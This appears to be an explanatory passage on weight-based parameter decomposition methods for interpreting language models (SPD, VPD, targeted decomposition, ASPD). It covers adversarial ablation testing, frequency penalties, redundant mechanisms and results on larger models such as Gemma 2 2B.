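SPD's predictors have too little information for language. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the word "bank" has the same representation both times, a predictor whose only input is this representation has to give a subcomponent the same importance at both places, even though the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager".

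VPD replaces the separate predictors with one larger network that takes as input the model's activations from every layer and text position, so it can give the two words different scores. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better design to improve the predictions. They also suggest predicting degrees of importance, because the current method mostly sorts subcomponents into important and unimportant, while their effects vary continuously.

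The predictions can also change between runs because the subcomponents do. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had average cosine similarities of 0.48 for U and 0.52 for V, compared with about 0.13 before training. The frequency of uses that change the output therefore describes a subcomponent found in one run, and another run may divide the same weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition.

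### Combinations that random scaling misses

Random scaling can miss harmful combinations because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents are marked unimportant, and half add 0.1 to an output while the other half subtract 0.1. Scaling them at random typically changes the output by about 0.3. Switching off only the 50 that subtract would change it by 5, but random draws will almost never produce that combination.

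Bushnaq and colleagues found that when decompositions were trained with random scaling alone, some combinations of r values made the model's predictions worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible. It then trains the subcomponents to withstand these combinations as well as random ones.

The protection is only partial. The researchers tested the finished decomposition with new adversaries and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. After 20 optimization steps it was 0.83, above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues required before calling a group of neurons necessary. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

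Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete protection would be too strict. Networks contain many idle mechanisms that each add a little noise, and an adversary can always select the noise that points in one direction. To limit this, they make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a test batch, so it has to find a fault common to many texts. They also argue that people who edit a model are unlikely to choose such a finely tuned combination by accident. This argument is plausible for a few edits but less reassuring for pruning, because a rule that deletes thousands of subcomponents with something in common doesn't produce a random combination.

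### Splitting and merging

A penalty on importance could reward a method for splitting one subcomponent into several specialized ones. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 6 in three different contexts. Replacing it with three subcomponents that each contribute 6 in one context would lower the frequency of each. But all three respond to much the same input, so in each context, random scaling would leave the two that are supposed to be inactive at half strength on average. The total would then average 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and the reconstruction loss would rise.

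In the language model, giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents left the number in use at 6,500 to 7,000. (This count includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, a different rule from the one used for the figure of 9,972.) For transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with capacity.

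SPD showed some apparent splitting when β₃ was too high. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this to a math bug that allowed negative importances. The splitting largely disappeared once the researchers fixed the bug.

The opposite error also occurs, when one subcomponent carries two unrelated mechanisms. The ordinary penalty doesn't discourage this, because one subcomponent used on eight tokens costs the same as two used on four each. VPD adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than frequency. If s is the sum of g^p over a batch of tokens,

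frequency penalty = s × log₂(1 + s).

With every g equal to 1, the penalty is now 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 18.6 for the pair, so separating them lowers it. The formula also penalizes each use of a common subcomponent more heavily. With VPD's settings, the penalty per use is about five times as large for a subcomponent needed on half the tokens in a batch as for one needed on a single token. When uses have equally small effects, the penalty is therefore more likely to discard those of common subcomponents than those of rare ones.

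### Backups and rare mechanisms

The count can still miss a mechanism that serves as a backup for another. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever at least one of two subcomponents is present. Training can give one of them a g of 1 and the other a g of 0, but it can't give both a g of 0, because some random draws would scale both down. This avoids the problem with scoring each removal separately, which would mark both as safe to delete. But the backup's frequency of consequential use is still zero, even though the model would depend on it without the first.

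In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) call the loss of redundant mechanisms an unsettled problem. They use their method, targeted parameter decomposition, to look for the mechanisms behind a chosen kind of input, and leave the rest of each matrix as one large piece. They also run general text through the model during training so that the small pieces interfere as little as possible with other inputs.

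The method found 248 subcomponents in a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some mattered for only one of the two phrases. Removing the ones specific to a phrase erased its completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. A decomposition trained on the two phrases alone found subcomponents whose removal badly damaged the model's output on other text.

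### Larger models

VPD has not yet worked well on a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one subcomponent was used and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Poor tuning may partly explain this result, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings need extensive adjustment for each new model.

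Cao and colleagues reached 62% with their method, ASPD, which they also ran on a model with 8 billion parameters. ASPD trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. But it counts a subcomponent as used whenever a matching feature in the model's activations is active, and it drops the random and adversarial removal tests. Its counts are therefore closer to ordinary usage frequency, and finding which uses change the model's final output again requires measuring impact separately.
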